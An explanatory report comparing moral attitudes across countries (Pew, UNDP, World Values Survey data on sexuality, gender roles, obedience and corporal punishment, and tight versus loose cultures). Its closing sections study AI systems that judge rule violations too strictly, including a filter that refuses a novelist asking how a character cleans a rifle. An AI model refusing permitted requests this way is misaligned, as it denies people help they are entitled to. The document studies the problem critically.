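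Older people are generally stricter, most clearly on marijuana, which they condemn more often than younger people do in 19 of the 25 countries. Affairs are the exception. In Canada, 85 percent of people under 40 say affairs are wrong, compared with 73 percent of those 40 and over. Less educated people object more to nearly all of the nine behaviors. In Mexico, 70 percent of adults without a secondary education condemn marijuana, compared with 39 percent of those with one.

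Views of homosexuality differ greatly by religion in some countries and hardly at all in others. In the United States, 51 percent of Christians and 13 percent of people without a religion call homosexuality wrong. In India, the figure is 59 percent for both Hindus and Muslims, and in Kenya, Christians and Muslims differ by 2 points. Christians' views also vary widely between countries, with the share who call homosexuality wrong ranging from 6 percent in Germany to 98 percent in Nigeria. Among American Christians, views differ by denomination, with 59 percent of Protestants and 34 percent of Catholics calling it wrong.

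In Brazil, 66 percent of people without a religion condemn abortion, compared with 7 percent of Christians in Sweden. The Brazilian figure comes from only 131 interviews, so chance could move it by about 8 points, but the gap is far larger. In Israel, Muslims are much more likely than Jews to condemn homosexuality (75 percent against 40) but less likely to condemn abortion outright (33 percent against 43), partly because 38 percent of Muslims said that it depends on the situation. A user's religion alone would therefore give an assistant little basis for guessing the user's opinion on abortion.

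### Changes since 2013

Pew asked about seven of the nine behaviors in 22 of the same countries in 2013, except in India, where it asked the following winter. The next table gives the percentage who called a behavior unacceptable, with the earlier figure first.

| Country | Homosexuality | Abortion | Divorce | Affairs | Contraceptives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 37 → 39 | 49 → 47 | 22 → 23 | 84 → 90 | 7 → 8 |
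| Japan | 31 → 21 | 28 → 18 | 13 → 7 | 69 → 65 | 5 → 6 |
| South Korea | 57 → 56 | 58 → 42 | 25 → 12 | 81 → 83 | 14 → 10 |
| Mexico | 40 → 24 | 63 → 60 | 33 → 24 | 73 → 76 | 14 → 11 |
| Brazil | 39 → 28 | 79 → 73 | 24 → 21 | 84 → 77 | 8 → 18 |
| South Africa | 62 → 49 | 61 → 65 | 40 → 38 | 65 → 69 | 15 → 27 |
| Kenya | 88 → 80 | 82 → 81 | 59 → 30 | 80 → 70 | 33 → 28 |
| India | 67 → 59 | 58 → 67 | 53 → 65 | 62 → 77 | 22 → 48 |
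| Indonesia | 93 → 93 | 89 → 93 | 57 → 45 | 93 → 92 | 10 → 28 |
| Nigeria | 85 → 96 | 80 → 86 | 61 → 55 | 77 → 83 | 54 → 47 |

Disapproval of divorce fell in 11 of the 22 countries. It fell most in Kenya, where it halved, though Kenyans' views on abortion hardly changed over the same period. Nigerians became more accepting of divorce, contraception and alcohol but stricter about homosexuality, abortion and affairs.

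India is the main exception to the decline in disapproval of divorce. Indians became stricter about six of the seven behaviors, including alcohol and gambling. Only disapproval of homosexuality fell, perhaps partly because India's Supreme Court struck down the ban on gay sex in 2018. Some of the rise in disapproval of divorce may come from more people giving a definite answer rather than from people changing their minds, because the share who said that it depends or gave no answer fell from 19 to 10 percent.

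Most surprisingly, disapproval of contraception more than doubled in India and rose by at least 10 points in Indonesia, South Africa and Brazil. Pew Research Center's *What's morally acceptable?*, which presents the earlier survey, notes that the question did not specify a kind of contraceptive. Some respondents may have thought of a married couple who want no more children, and others of teenagers with condoms. If what people typically pictured changed between the surveys, their answers could have changed even if their views on family planning did not.

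American disapproval of homosexuality has probably fallen, even though it appears unchanged. Pew Research Center's *Key facts about same-sex marriage around the world* (2026) reports that support for same-sex marriage in the United States rose from 35 percent in 2001 to 63 percent in 2023. Pew also moved its American survey from the telephone to the internet after 2013, which could hide a decline in disapproval if people admit it more readily online. Disapproval of homosexuality also appears to have fallen sharply in Greece, from 45 to 30 percent, and in Poland, from 44 to 28 percent, but these drops are uncertain because the surveys there switched from home visits to phone calls.

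Comparing Pew's international medians over time would be a worse mistake. The median is the figure for the middle country when the surveyed countries are ranked. Median disapproval of homosexuality was 59 percent across the 40 countries of the earlier survey and 28 percent across the 25 countries of the 2025 survey. Much of the drop occurred because the later survey left out Egypt, Jordan, Pakistan, Ghana, Uganda and other countries where nearly everyone had disapproved. In the 22 countries surveyed both times, the median fell only from about 40 to 28 percent. These medians also don't take population into account.

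### The Gender Social Norms Index

The Gender Social Norms Index is the widest comparison of views on the roles of women and men at work and in politics, which Pew's nine behaviors do not include. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) calculates the index from World Values Survey answers. UNDP's *Breaking Down Gender Biases* (2023), the second edition, covers 80 countries and territories with 85 percent of the world's people and uses interviews from 2010 to 2022.

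According to UNDP, almost half of people worldwide think men make better political leaders than women, 43 percent think men make better business executives, and 28 percent think university is more important for men. UNDP also found that close to 90 percent of people have at least one bias against women (87 percent of women and 90 percent of men).

That headline depends on what UNDP counts as a bias. The index uses seven questions, and one biased answer is enough.

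| Question | Range of answers | Counted as bias |
|---|---|---|
| Are equal rights for women essential to democracy? | 0 (against democracy), 1 (not essential) to 10 (essential) | 0 to 7 |
| Do men make better political leaders? | Strongly agree to strongly disagree | Agree or strongly agree |
| Is university more important for men? | Strongly agree to strongly disagree | Agree or strongly agree |
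| Should men have more right to a job? | Agree, neither, disagree | Agree |
| Do men make better business executives? | Strongly agree to strongly disagree | Agree or strongly agree |
| Is it justifiable for a man to beat his wife? | 1 (never) to 10 (always) | 2 to 10 |
| Is abortion justifiable? | 1 (never) to 10 (always) | 1 |

An index built this way produces a high total even when each bias is rare. If each of the seven questions got a biased answer from 10 percent of people, and the answers were unrelated, 52 percent would have at least one bias (1 − 0.9⁷). UNDP also calculates a stricter version that requires at least two biases.

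The cut-off for wife-beating is the strictest. UNDP reports that more than a quarter of people believe it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, but this counts everyone who chose a number from 2 to 10. Under the King's College London rule described earlier, a 2 or a 3 would count as "not justifiable". UNDP's choice can be defended on the grounds that a person who answers 2 has declined to say "never", and that some people probably hide their approval of violence from an interviewer. But a 2 may also be a careless way of saying no. The data support the weaker claim that more than a quarter of people do not completely rule out wife-beating, which is still disturbing.

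For abortion, UNDP uses the same scale in the opposite direction, and only a 1 counts as bias. This is the most common of the seven biases, at 58 percent. The index counts a woman who runs a company and votes for female candidates as biased against women if she believes that abortion is never justified because it kills a child. UNDP treats the question as an indicator of support for women's reproductive rights, which people who regard abortion as such a right will find reasonable. But this woman's reason concerns the fetus, not the abilities or status of women. The 90 percent figure therefore combines opinions about women's roles with one side of the dispute over abortion.

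The separate answers are more useful for learning what people think of women's roles, but they also need careful interpretation. Someone who agrees that "men make better political leaders" may believe that men have more natural ability, or may be observing that officials and voters in their society take orders more readily from a man. By contrast, the question of whether men should have more right to a job is clearly about what women are owed.

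Bias on the seven questions is correlated with how housework and income are divided between women and men. In the quarter of countries with the least bias, women spend about twice as much time as men on housework and care, compared with over six times as much in the quarter with the most bias. UNDP also finds that income gaps between men and women are now more closely related to these attitudes than to gaps in schooling. In the 59 countries where women are better educated than men, the average income gap is still 39 percent in men's favor. Attitudes could cause such gaps by discouraging employers from promoting women. The gaps could also cause the attitudes, because people who rarely see a woman in charge may conclude that women are bad at leading.

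People can also misjudge what their neighbors think. UNDP cites research by Leonardo Bursztyn and two colleagues in Saudi Arabia, where most married men privately supported women working outside the home but believed far fewer other men did. Saudi Arabia would look more permissive in a survey of men's private opinions than in a survey of what men think other men believe.

Attitudes to women's roles have changed slowly. In the 38 countries with data from both of the latest two waves of the World Values Survey, the share of people with at least one bias fell from 86.9 to 84.6 percent. It fell by 3 points among men and 1.5 among women. The share without any bias rose in 27 of these countries, most of all in Germany, and fell in the other 11, most of all in Chile and South Korea. Only 16 of the increases and 7 of the decreases were statistically significant.

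### China

In Pew's 2013 survey, 74 percent of Chinese adults disapproved of affairs, 61 percent of homosexuality and 58 percent of sex between unmarried adults. Fewer objected to abortion (37 percent), divorce (25 percent) or contraception (13 percent). Chinese respondents were less likely than Americans to condemn abortion, but about twice as likely to condemn premarital sex. The Chinese state had promoted contraception and abortion for decades to limit family size, which may have made them seem ordinary.

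In the same year Pew also asked whether society should accept homosexuality, and 21 percent of Chinese said yes, up from 17 percent in 2007 (Pew Research Center, 2014). But 30 percent had called homosexuality morally acceptable or not a moral issue, so some people who saw nothing immoral in it still did not want society to accept it. A developer could get a different picture of Chinese opinion depending on which question they used.

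These answers are too old to represent Chinese opinion today, and trends in neighboring countries are little help in updating them. In South Korea, the share who wanted society to accept homosexuality rose from 18 percent in 2007 to 39 percent in 2013, but moral disapproval has barely changed since. In Japan, disapproval fell by a third between 2013 and 2025.

The evidence on women's roles is somewhat newer, because China is one of the 38 countries where UNDP measured change up to 2022. The share of people with none of the seven biases rose slightly in China, while in South Korea it fell more than in any of the other countries except Chile.

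## Obedience, authority and the physical punishment of children

Chinese adults are about twice as likely as Americans to condemn sex before marriage, but less than a third as likely to say children should learn obedience. The obedience figures come from a World Values Survey question about what children should learn at home. In the seventh wave, respondents chose up to five "especially important" qualities from a list of 11: good manners, independence, hard work, responsibility, imagination, tolerance, thrift, determination, religious faith, unselfishness and obedience.

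Four of these make up the autonomy index, one of the inputs to the cultural map. A country's average score follows from the percentages of people who choose each of them:

autonomy = (independence + determination − obedience − religious faith) / 100

King's College London's *Parenting priorities* (2023) gives the percentages for 24 countries, and the table shows 12 of them. The index values come from rounded percentages, so they may be off by a hundredth or two.

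| Country | Obedience | Independence | Determination | Religious faith | Autonomy index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 3 | 60 | 63 | 4 | 1.16 |
| Sweden | 7 | 66 | 41 | 5 | 0.95 |
| China | 6 | 79 | 21 | 1 | 0.93 |
| France | 26 | 36 | 47 | 9 | 0.48 |
| United States | 21 | 56 | 39 | 32 | 0.42 |
| Spain | 41 | 47 | 38 | 15 | 0.29 |
| Iran | 34 | 33 | 57 | 55 | 0.01 |
| Poland | 21 | 28 | 25 | 33 | −0.01 |
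| Indonesia | 32 | 54 | 23 | 75 | −0.30 |
| Mexico | 57 | 33 | 24 | 32 | −0.32 |
| Nigeria | 58 | 31 | 21 | 73 | −0.79 |
| Egypt | 56 | 14 | 11 | 82 | −1.13 |

The index does not separate the West from everyone else. Japan has the highest score of the 24 countries, and China's is about the same as Sweden's. Spaniards choose obedience more often than Iranians or Indonesians do, and Indonesians choose independence far more often than the French do. Poland and Iran both score close to zero. Iranians often choose both determination and religious faith, which cancel out in the index, while Poles choose neither very often.

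Because respondents have only five choices, someone who leaves out obedience isn't necessarily against it. At least 70 percent of Chinese respondents chose each of good manners, independence, responsibility and hard work, which left little room for anything else. In China, 98 percent also say that adult children have a duty to provide long-term care for their parents, compared with 31 percent in the United Kingdom and 26 percent in Japan. Chinese parents may want a child who makes her own decisions as a young adult and still looks after them in old age.

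Obedience has lost much of its appeal in several Western countries within a few decades. The share of people who chose it from a list of qualities fell from 42 percent in 1990 to 12 percent in 2022 in the United Kingdom, and from 39 percent in 1990 to 21 percent in 2017 in the United States. Among Britons born before 1945, the share also fell, from 56 percent in 1999 to 24 percent in 2020. Changes to the list may explain part of this, but the drop fits poorly with Inglehart's view that people mostly keep the values they formed when young.

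### Respect for authority

The World Values Survey has a separate question about authority in general. Interviewers ask whether "greater respect for authority" in the near future would be good or bad, or whether the respondent doesn't mind. In the American survey of 2017, 55 percent of respondents called it good, 32 percent didn't mind and 12 percent called it bad (IHSN). In Cyprus in 2019, 41 percent called it good and 17 percent called it bad (IHSN). Among all respondents in the fifth wave, from 2005 to 2009, 59 percent called it good and 11 percent called it bad (IHSN). These percentages are based on raw counts, without weights for age, sex or the size of each country's population.

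Most Americans in the survey would welcome more respect for authority, although only about one in five choose obedience as a quality to encourage in children. The two answers are compatible, since someone can want pupils to listen to teachers and also to learn to think for themselves.

The word "greater" makes countries hard to compare on this question. Someone who values authority highly may answer "don't mind" because they think people already respect it enough, while someone who wants only a little deference may answer "good" because they see none around them. The question also doesn't specify whose authority, so one respondent may think of the police and another of grandparents.

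### Insecurity and religion

In Inglehart and Welzel's theory, people who live with insecurity have good reason to follow the rules of the group that protects them. The same reasoning applies to children, because an obedient child is easier to keep safe on a dangerous street.

Some American evidence supports this. *A Stairway to Success* (Agostinelli, Doepke and colleagues, 2025) classed respondents as authoritarian if they chose obedience or rated "parents beating children" above 3 on the ten-point justifiability scale. Americans who think that most people can be trusted were 7 percentage points less likely to be authoritarian than those who don't, even after the researchers adjusted for education, religion, race, sex and age. The difference between safe and unsafe neighborhoods was 7 points on a measure based on street violence, but practically zero on a broader measure of neighborhood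 quality.

Religion is also linked to valuing obedience. In wave 7 data from 64 countries, Agostinelli and colleagues found that religious people were 12 points more likely than others to be authoritarian. Across the 24 countries in the King's College London data, the share of people who want children to learn religious faith has a correlation of 0.75 with the share who want them to learn obedience. This may be because, as Doepke and Zilibotti suggest in *Parenting with Style* (2017), parents who believe in a fixed divine order see it as their duty to pass on fixed truths and have less reason to encourage a child to experiment. But religion can't explain why Mexicans choose obedience nearly three times as often as Americans, since 32 percent in both countries choose religious faith.

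### Parenting as a response to the economy

The economists Matthias Doepke and Fabrizio Zilibotti argue that parents also adapt to the economy their children will enter. In their model, parents have two motives. Altruism makes them want the child to be happy by the child's own standards. Paternalism makes them judge the child's life by their own standards, which usually give more weight to the future. A parent who gives paternalism the weight λ, between 0 and 1, values the child's life as:

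λ × (its value by the parent's standards) + (1 − λ) × (its value by the child's standards)

If λ is 0, parent and child never disagree, so the parent has no reason to demand obedience. If λ is higher, the parent has three options, described here in the psychologist Diana Baumrind's terms. A permissive parent lets a teenager decide whether to study or play football. An authoritative parent tries to make him want to study, then leaves the decision to him. An authoritarian parent takes the ball away so that he can't play.

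The best approach for parents depends on how people earn a living. Strict control does a child little harm where most children take over their parents' farm or trade, because parents already know what the child needs to learn. But if children have to find work that suits their own talents, control keeps them from discovering what they are good at, so parents do better to encourage ambition if schooling pays well, or to leave the child alone if it makes little difference. The choice matters more where inequality is high, because a child who fails at school falls further behind.

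Doepke and Zilibotti tested this with survey answers from 16 countries that belonged to the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, before 1994. They classed people as authoritarian if they chose obedience, authoritative if they chose hard work but not obedience, and permissive if they chose independence or imagination but neither of the other two. They measured inequality by dividing the earnings of a worker near the top (the 90th percentile) by those of a worker near the bottom (the 10th percentile). This ratio ranged from 1.9 to 5.

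More unequal countries had fewer permissive respondents (a correlation of −0.63) and more authoritative ones (0.72), but inequality was only weakly correlated with the authoritarian style (0.25). The link was closer in a regression on individual answers, where each extra point on the inequality ratio went with 2.3 times the odds of a respondent being authoritarian rather than permissive, and 2.7 times the odds of being authoritative rather than permissive.

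The evidence is weaker outside this group of countries. When Doepke and Zilibotti added nine countries that joined the OECD later and compared each country with itself over time, the link with inequality disappeared. Their explanation of obedience in poorer countries depends largely on two broader correlations: the authoritarian style is more common where more people work in agriculture, and less common where more young people go to university. Inglehart and Welzel's theory would also predict this pattern.

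China fits the model well, because exams decide careers there, and 71 percent of Chinese respondents choose hard work while very few choose obedience. European history fits it too. Doepke and Zilibotti cite a historian who examined 200 pieces of advice on raising children from before 1770, when most Europeans still worked in agriculture, and found that all but three recommended that fathers beat their children.

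If the model is right, a Nigerian mother who chooses obedience may be judging what will help a child get by in Nigeria. She might choose differently if she were raising a child in Stockholm. The survey question does not distinguish this practical judgment from a moral belief that children everywhere should obey.

### How many children adults hit, and how many caregivers approve

*Violent discipline*, which UNICEF updated in June 2026, estimates that about 1.2 billion children, roughly half of the world's children, are physically punished at home. UNICEF's definition ranges from shaking or a slap on the hand to repeated beating as hard as possible. If shouting and insults are included, the number rises to 1.6 billion, or two in three children.

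UNICEF relies mainly on household surveys that ask about the previous month. The World Health Organization (WHO) fact sheet *Corporal punishment of children and health* (2026) gives the same 1.2 billion as a yearly figure, but a true yearly count would presumably be higher. Rates differ widely between countries. According to The Morning's *WHO report* (2025), 77 percent of parents in Togo reported using physical punishment in the past month, compared with 30 percent in Kazakhstan.

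The global estimate involves some guesswork. UNICEF's *Data Brief on Violence against Children at Home* (2025) says the data come from 102 countries with 52 percent of the world's children. In Central and Southern Asia they cover only 18 percent, because India, the region's most populous country, has no comparable national data. UNICEF assumes that children in India have the same experiences as children in the rest of the region.

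Far fewer caregivers believe physical punishment is necessary than use it. Slightly more than one in four mothers and other primary caregivers say it is necessary to raise and educate a child properly, according to UNICEF's *Nearly 400 million young children worldwide regularly experience violent discipline at home* (2024). This estimate covers 93 countries, where about half of the world's women aged 15 to 49 live.

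Even if every caregiver who thinks physical punishment is necessary lived in a household where adults use it, about half of the children who are hit would still have a caregiver who doesn't consider it necessary. This is a rough calculation, because the two estimates cover different countries and one counts children while the other counts caregivers. It is also possible that another adult in the household did the hitting.

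People who don't believe in physical punishment may still use it for many reasons, including anger and exhaustion. NPR's *15 states have laws that allow corporal punishment in schools* (2026) describes an Arkansas mother, Tessa Davis, whose son's school offered her a choice between a three-day suspension and a paddling. She couldn't afford to miss three days of work, so she let her husband decide. He chose the paddling because he had been paddled himself, and she regretted it instantly.

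### What the law allows

Seventy states prohibit all physical punishment of children, including at home, and another 25 have committed to a full ban, according to the campaign group End Corporal Punishment of Children. Thailand, the Czech Republic and Switzerland adopted bans in 2025. The share of children protected by these bans is much smaller than the share of states that have adopted them, because China, India and the United States have not. Save the Children New Zealand's *International Day to End Corporal Punishment* puts the share of children protected at only 14 percent, although this may not include the latest bans.

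The United States is unusual among rich Western countries. State laws confirm that parents may punish their children physically, according to End Corporal Punishment of Children's *Country Report for the USA* (2017). Public schools reported almost 32,000 cases of physical punishment in the 2021–22 school year, nearly all in eight states, mostly in the South. An advocate for a national ban told NPR that the practice can stem from religious belief and community norms there.

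Law and opinion don't always change together. In Japan, 97 percent of people already rejected beating children in 2019, the year before the country banned physical punishment. Brazil banned it in 2014, but four years later only 41 percent of Brazilians rejected beating. WHO notes that reported punishment sometimes rises after a ban because people become more aware of it.

### Which majority an AI would follow

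The majority position on physical punishment depends on whether one counts practice, beliefs or laws. About half of children experience it, nearly three quarters of caregivers do not call it necessary, and about two thirds of countries allow at least some of it. A model that followed common practice would treat smacking as normal, while one that followed caregivers' stated beliefs would not recommend it.

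A reference population's moral opinion is what its people think is right, so the figure for belief is more relevant. But "not necessary" is weaker than "wrong". A father may think he could raise his son without smacking him and still see nothing wrong with an occasional smack. The World Values Survey question on whether parents beating children can be justified is closer to a moral question. The table shows the answers, in percent, for ten of the 18 countries for which King's College London gives results, using the cut-offs described earlier.

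| Country | Chose obedience | Beating not justifiable (1–3) | Maybe (4–7) | Justifiable (8–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 3 | 97 | 2 | 1 |
| United States | 21 | 83 | 14 | 4 |
| Iran | 34 | 81 | 13 | 6 |
| South Korea | 5 | 79 | 20 | 1 |
| Indonesia | 32 | 77 | 17 | 6 |
| Mexico | 57 | 64 | 26 | 9 |
| China | 6 | 62 | 30 | 9 |
| Egypt | 56 | 42 | 53 | 5 |
| Brazil | 43 | 41 | 39 | 18 |
| Nigeria | 58 | 25 | 36 | 38 |

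In 14 of the 18 countries, most people say that beating children is not justifiable. The exceptions are Nigeria, Morocco, Brazil and Egypt, where there is no majority calling it justifiable either. The results for Iran and Mexico show that people who value obedience don't necessarily approve of beating. India is missing from these figures too.

However, "beating" is a strong word, and many people who reject it may accept a slap on the hand. The survey therefore gives a model good grounds to assume that most people in most of these countries reject severe beating, but it does not show what they think of milder punishment.

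### Whether punishment does less harm where it is normal

A defender of physical punishment could argue that it does less harm where everyone does it, because a child may see smacking as ordinary care if all her friends get smacked too. If she is the only one in her class, she may conclude that her parents don't love her.

Jennifer Lansford and colleagues tested this idea in *Physical Discipline and Children's Adjustment* (2005). They interviewed 336 pairs of mothers and children in China, India, Italy, Kenya, the Philippines and Thailand about how often the mothers used physical discipline and how common they thought it was among other families. The researchers compared the answers with the children's aggression and anxiety.

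In all six countries, children whose mothers physically punished them more often were more aggressive and anxious, though the link was weaker where people saw physical punishment as normal. A later study of 292 mothers and children in the same countries, by Elizabeth Gershoff, Lansford and others (2010), again linked physical punishment to both problems and found only some signs that children's views of what is normal affected the link.

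Larger studies also link physical punishment to worse outcomes in many societies. Across 49 low- and middle-income countries, children who experienced physical punishment were 24 percent less likely to be developmentally on track, according to End Corporal Punishment of Children's *WHO publishes first report on corporal punishment*. Jorge Cuartas and colleagues (2025) reviewed 195 studies from 92 such countries and found that physical punishment was associated with worse results on 16 of the 19 outcomes they examined.

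Nearly all these studies are observational, so part of the link may exist because difficult children provoke more punishment. Poverty and stress can also make both punishment and behavior problems more likely. In a 2013 review of studies that followed children over time, Christopher Ferguson concluded that the effects of spanking were minimal once researchers took earlier behavior into account. His result casts doubt on how much harm a mild smack does, but it doesn't show that smacking helps.

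WHO goes further and says that physical punishment harms children and has no positive outcomes. This is relevant to caregivers who call it necessary, because they are partly making the factual claim that children turn out badly without it. But a parent who sees smacking as a right, or as a duty set down in scripture, could accept all the evidence on harm and still disagree with WHO about whether it is wrong.

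## How strictly societies and AI systems enforce norms

Two families can share a norm but enforce it differently. Both may teach their children to stand up when a grandparent comes in, but only one scolds or smacks a child who stays on the sofa. Psychologists call a society tight if it has strong norms and tolerates little deviation from them, and loose if it has weak norms and tolerates more deviation.

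Tightness, or how strictly a society enforces its norms, is separate from which norms it has. One town can be tight about religious dress and another about recycling and punctuality. The surveys on divorce and homosexuality measure which acts people disapprove of, but not what they do when a neighbor commits one. A developer who wants an AI to follow a population's moral opinion also has to decide how strictly the AI should apply it.

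### Tightness in 33 nations

The psychologist Michele Gelfand and more than 40 co-authors published the best-known comparison, *Differences Between Tight and Loose Cultures* (2011). Between 2000 and 2003 they surveyed 6,823 people in 33 nations, counting Hong Kong and the former East and West Germany separately. Respondents rated from 1 to 6 how far they agreed with six statements about their country:

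- There are many norms that people should follow.
- Expectations about behavior are clear in most situations.
- People agree on what is appropriate.
- People are largely free to choose how they behave (scored in reverse).
- Others strongly disapprove when someone behaves inappropriately.
- People nearly always comply with norms.

To correct for the tendency to agree with survey statements, the researchers subtracted each person's average answer across the whole survey, then multiplied the results by ten. The table shows some of the scores beside the percentage of adults who told Pew in 2025 that homosexuality is morally unacceptable.

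| Country | Tightness | Homosexuality unacceptable (Pew) |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | 12.3 | – |
| India | 11.0 | 59 |
| South Korea | 10.0 | 56 |
| Norway | 9.5 | – |
| Turkey | 9.2 | 80 |
| Japan | 8.6 | 21 |
| China | 7.9 | – |
| Mexico | 7.2 | 24 |
| France | 6.3 | 12 |
| United States | 5.1 | 39 |
| Greece | 3.9 | 30 |
| Brazil | 3.5 | 28 |
| Hungary | 2.9 | 34 |
| Ukraine | 1.6 | – |

People in tighter nations tend to find acts such as divorce, abortion, bribery and tax cheating less justifiable. The correlation is −0.48, so tightness accounts for 23 percent of the variation between nations in these judgments. Japan is much tighter than the United States, but the Japanese are only about half as likely as Americans to condemn homosexuality. Norway is the sixth-tightest of the 33 nations, even though it lies far toward the secular and self-expression ends of the cultural map.

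Other evidence suggests that the six statements do measure tightness. Respondents also rated how appropriate 12 behaviors, such as singing, flirting and arguing, are in 15 situations, such as a funeral, a bus and a party. People in tighter nations considered fewer of these combinations appropriate (a correlation of 0.55). Tighter nations also have more accurate public clocks and fewer left-handed writers, and are more likely to keep the death penalty.

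Gelfand and her co-authors explain tightness as a response to threats. People who face floods, hunger, epidemics or invasion have to coordinate, and one person who ignores the rules can endanger everyone else. After adjusting for national wealth, the researchers found that tightness correlates at 0.77 with population density in the year 1500, 0.52 with food deprivation, 0.47 with natural disasters and 0.41 with territorial threats from neighbors between 1918 and 2001. The correlations are based on only about 30 nations, and the researchers think causation probably runs in both directions. Norway's tightness is hard to explain this way, since few people lived there in 1500.

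### Weaknesses of the measure

The range from Pakistan to Ukraine is only 1.07 points on the six-point scale, though it looks wider because the scores are multiplied by ten. India and the United States are 0.59 points apart. Nationality accounts for 13 percent of the variation in individual answers, so people within a nation often disagree about how strict it is.

The samples were small and unrepresentative. About half of the respondents were students, and most nations had only one or two survey sites. The Ukrainian score is based on 184 people in Odessa, surveyed roughly a decade after the Soviet Union collapsed, when old rules had lost their force and new ones were still forming. It may be a poor guide to Ukraine today.

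Respondents also had to judge their own country without a common standard. A Norwegian who has never lived elsewhere may agree that Norway has many norms because she notices every one of them. Only one of the six statements was directly about how much freedom people have, and answers to it correlated only weakly with answers to the other five, so people can apparently feel that their country has many clear rules and still feel free in it.

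### What people do about a breach

A high tightness score does not show what happens to someone who breaks a rule. Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2021), in *Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies*, asked 22,863 people, most of them students, to consider ten scenes of rule-breaking, including listening to music on headphones at a funeral, singing in a library and using up a shared resource. Participants rated how appropriate it would be to make an angry remark to the person, gossip about them, avoid them in future or do nothing. Two of the scenes showed physical confrontation, which participants also rated.

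The table gives the average rating, from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 5 (extremely appropriate), and the correlations of countries' ratings with their tightness and median income.

| Response | Average rating | Correlation with tightness | Correlation with income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 2.67 | −0.30 | 0.45 |
| Angry remark | 2.61 | −0.05 | −0.36 |
| Gossip | 2.40 | −0.16 | 0.58 |
| Avoid the person | 2.02 | 0.37 | −0.37 |
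| Physical confrontation | 1.80 | 0.50 | −0.67 |

People in tighter countries are more willing to accept physical confrontation and avoidance, but no more willing to accept an angry remark. In richer countries, people rate gossip as more appropriate and direct punishment as less appropriate. So people in a loose, rich country may well disapprove of the man with the headphones, but they gossip about him instead of telling him. People rated doing nothing highest in 31 of the 57 countries and an angry remark highest in the other 26. In nearly every country, the worse the behavior was, the more appropriate people thought an angry remark was.

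The threat theory fits these data less well. Approval of physical confrontation is higher where infectious disease was historically common (0.47), but almost unrelated to how many threats people now see to their society (0.12). This is only indirect evidence against the theory, because past threats could have shaped customs that remained after the threats had passed.

The researchers shifted each person's 50 ratings so that everyone had the same average. This removes differences in how people use the scale, but it also hides cases where people in one country approve of every kind of response more than people elsewhere do. The shift also makes the responses look more like substitutes for one another than they are.

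A smaller study, *Cultural variations in perceptions and reactions to social norm transgressions* (Chen-Xia, Betancor and colleagues, 2023), found a clearer contrast between individual countries. It surveyed 398 people in the United Kingdom, Spain and China about uncivil behavior. Chinese respondents considered the offenders more immoral than British respondents did, and exerted more social control over them.

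### Everyday norms since 2000

Norms about behavior on a bus or at a party differ less between societies than norms about sex and religion. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025) reports how 25,422 people in 90 societies rated 15 behaviors in 10 situations. The ratings varied far more between situations than between societies. People nearly everywhere agree that talking is fine at a party and that kissing is out of place in a job interview.

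The remaining differences are related to how much people in a society put individuals ahead of the group, which the researchers call individualistic morality. They measured it by asking participants to choose between wrongs, such as causing someone pain or being disloyal to relatives. Scores ranged from −1.9 in Ethiopia to 1.3 in Sweden. For each extra point, people rated everyday behavior 0.28 points more appropriate on a six-point scale, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.9 points between Ethiopia and Sweden.

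However, the leniency of individualistic societies depends on the kind of behavior. They are relatively tolerant of behavior that people find vulgar, such as swearing, but relatively strict about behavior that people find inconsiderate, such as laughing out loud in a library.

Twelve of the behaviors were also in Gelfand's survey, so the researchers could compare answers about 20 years apart in 22 societies. The changes were small, and norms became more permissive overall by 0.03 points. Crying became more acceptable in all 22 societies (by 0.56 points on average), and listening to music on headphones became more acceptable in nearly all of them (by 0.48). Flirting and arguing became less acceptable, by 0.34 and 0.31 points.

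People became stricter about vulgar behavior, although the researchers had expected them to become more relaxed about it as concern for purity declined. The researchers suggest that people now object to vulgarity because they see it as a way of offending others. The data cover only two points in time, so they can't show when the change happened. The samples were again mostly young and not representative, and the scale of individualistic morality did not work in exactly the same way in every society.

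### How an AI system can be strict

An AI system can be strict in how readily it judges that someone broke a rule, in how it responds to the breach, and in how little weight it gives to excuses. A system can be strict in one of these ways and lenient in another. One system might class nearly every crude joke as offensive but still translate them all without comment, while another refuses to translate the few it finds offensive. A system that reprimands people for breaking a promise may or may not stop when it learns that they were in hospital.

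Balagopalan, Hadfield and colleagues (2023) found in *Judging facts, judging norms* that AI systems can judge rule violations too strictly without anyone intending it. Many AI systems learn from examples that people have labeled, and people give different labels depending on whether they are asked a factual question or whether a rule was broken. Suppose a school bans torn clothing, and a photo shows a pupil's jeans with a small hole at the knee. Someone asked whether the jeans are torn will say yes. Asked whether the pupil broke the dress code, the same person may say no, because the hole is too small to matter. A model trained on the factual answers and then used to enforce the dress code will report the pupil.

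In the study by Balagopalan and colleagues, models trained on factual labels judged violations more harshly than people who gave a verdict themselves. According to Neuroscience News' *AI Models Misjudge Rule Violations*, the study's senior author, Marzyeh Ghassemi, considers this worse than the familiar problem of biased labels. Models trained on biased verdicts at least reproduce human judgments, which models trained on factual labels do not. Balagopalan and colleagues also found that the choice of labels could affect a model's performance more than the size of its dataset.

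The result dates from 2023 and concerns models that learn one narrow judgment from labeled examples. Today's assistants learn from huge amounts of text and then, in part, from ratings of whole answers. A rater who picks the better of two answers makes a normative judgment, so the mechanism has less opportunity to affect these assistants. It could still affect a separate filter that a company places in front of an assistant. If the filter's developers trained it on whether a message mentions a weapon, a novelist who asks how her character would clean a rifle might get a refusal that hardly anyone would defend.

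### How well models know everyday norms

A model could also be too strict because it doesn't know what people find acceptable. Tests make this unlikely for American norms. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) combined 37 behaviors with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as belching in an elevator or reading in church. It used ratings from 555 Americans on a scale from 0 to 9, and language models had to estimate the average rating for each scenario.

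OpenAI's GPT-4.5 came closer to the average ratings than any of the 555 people did. Of three models released later, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than 98.7 percent of the people, GPT-5 better than 97.8 percent and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 better than 96.0 percent. The comparison favors the models because their task was to predict the average, while the people gave their own views. Someone who dislikes whistling will rate it low even if she knows that most people don't mind it.

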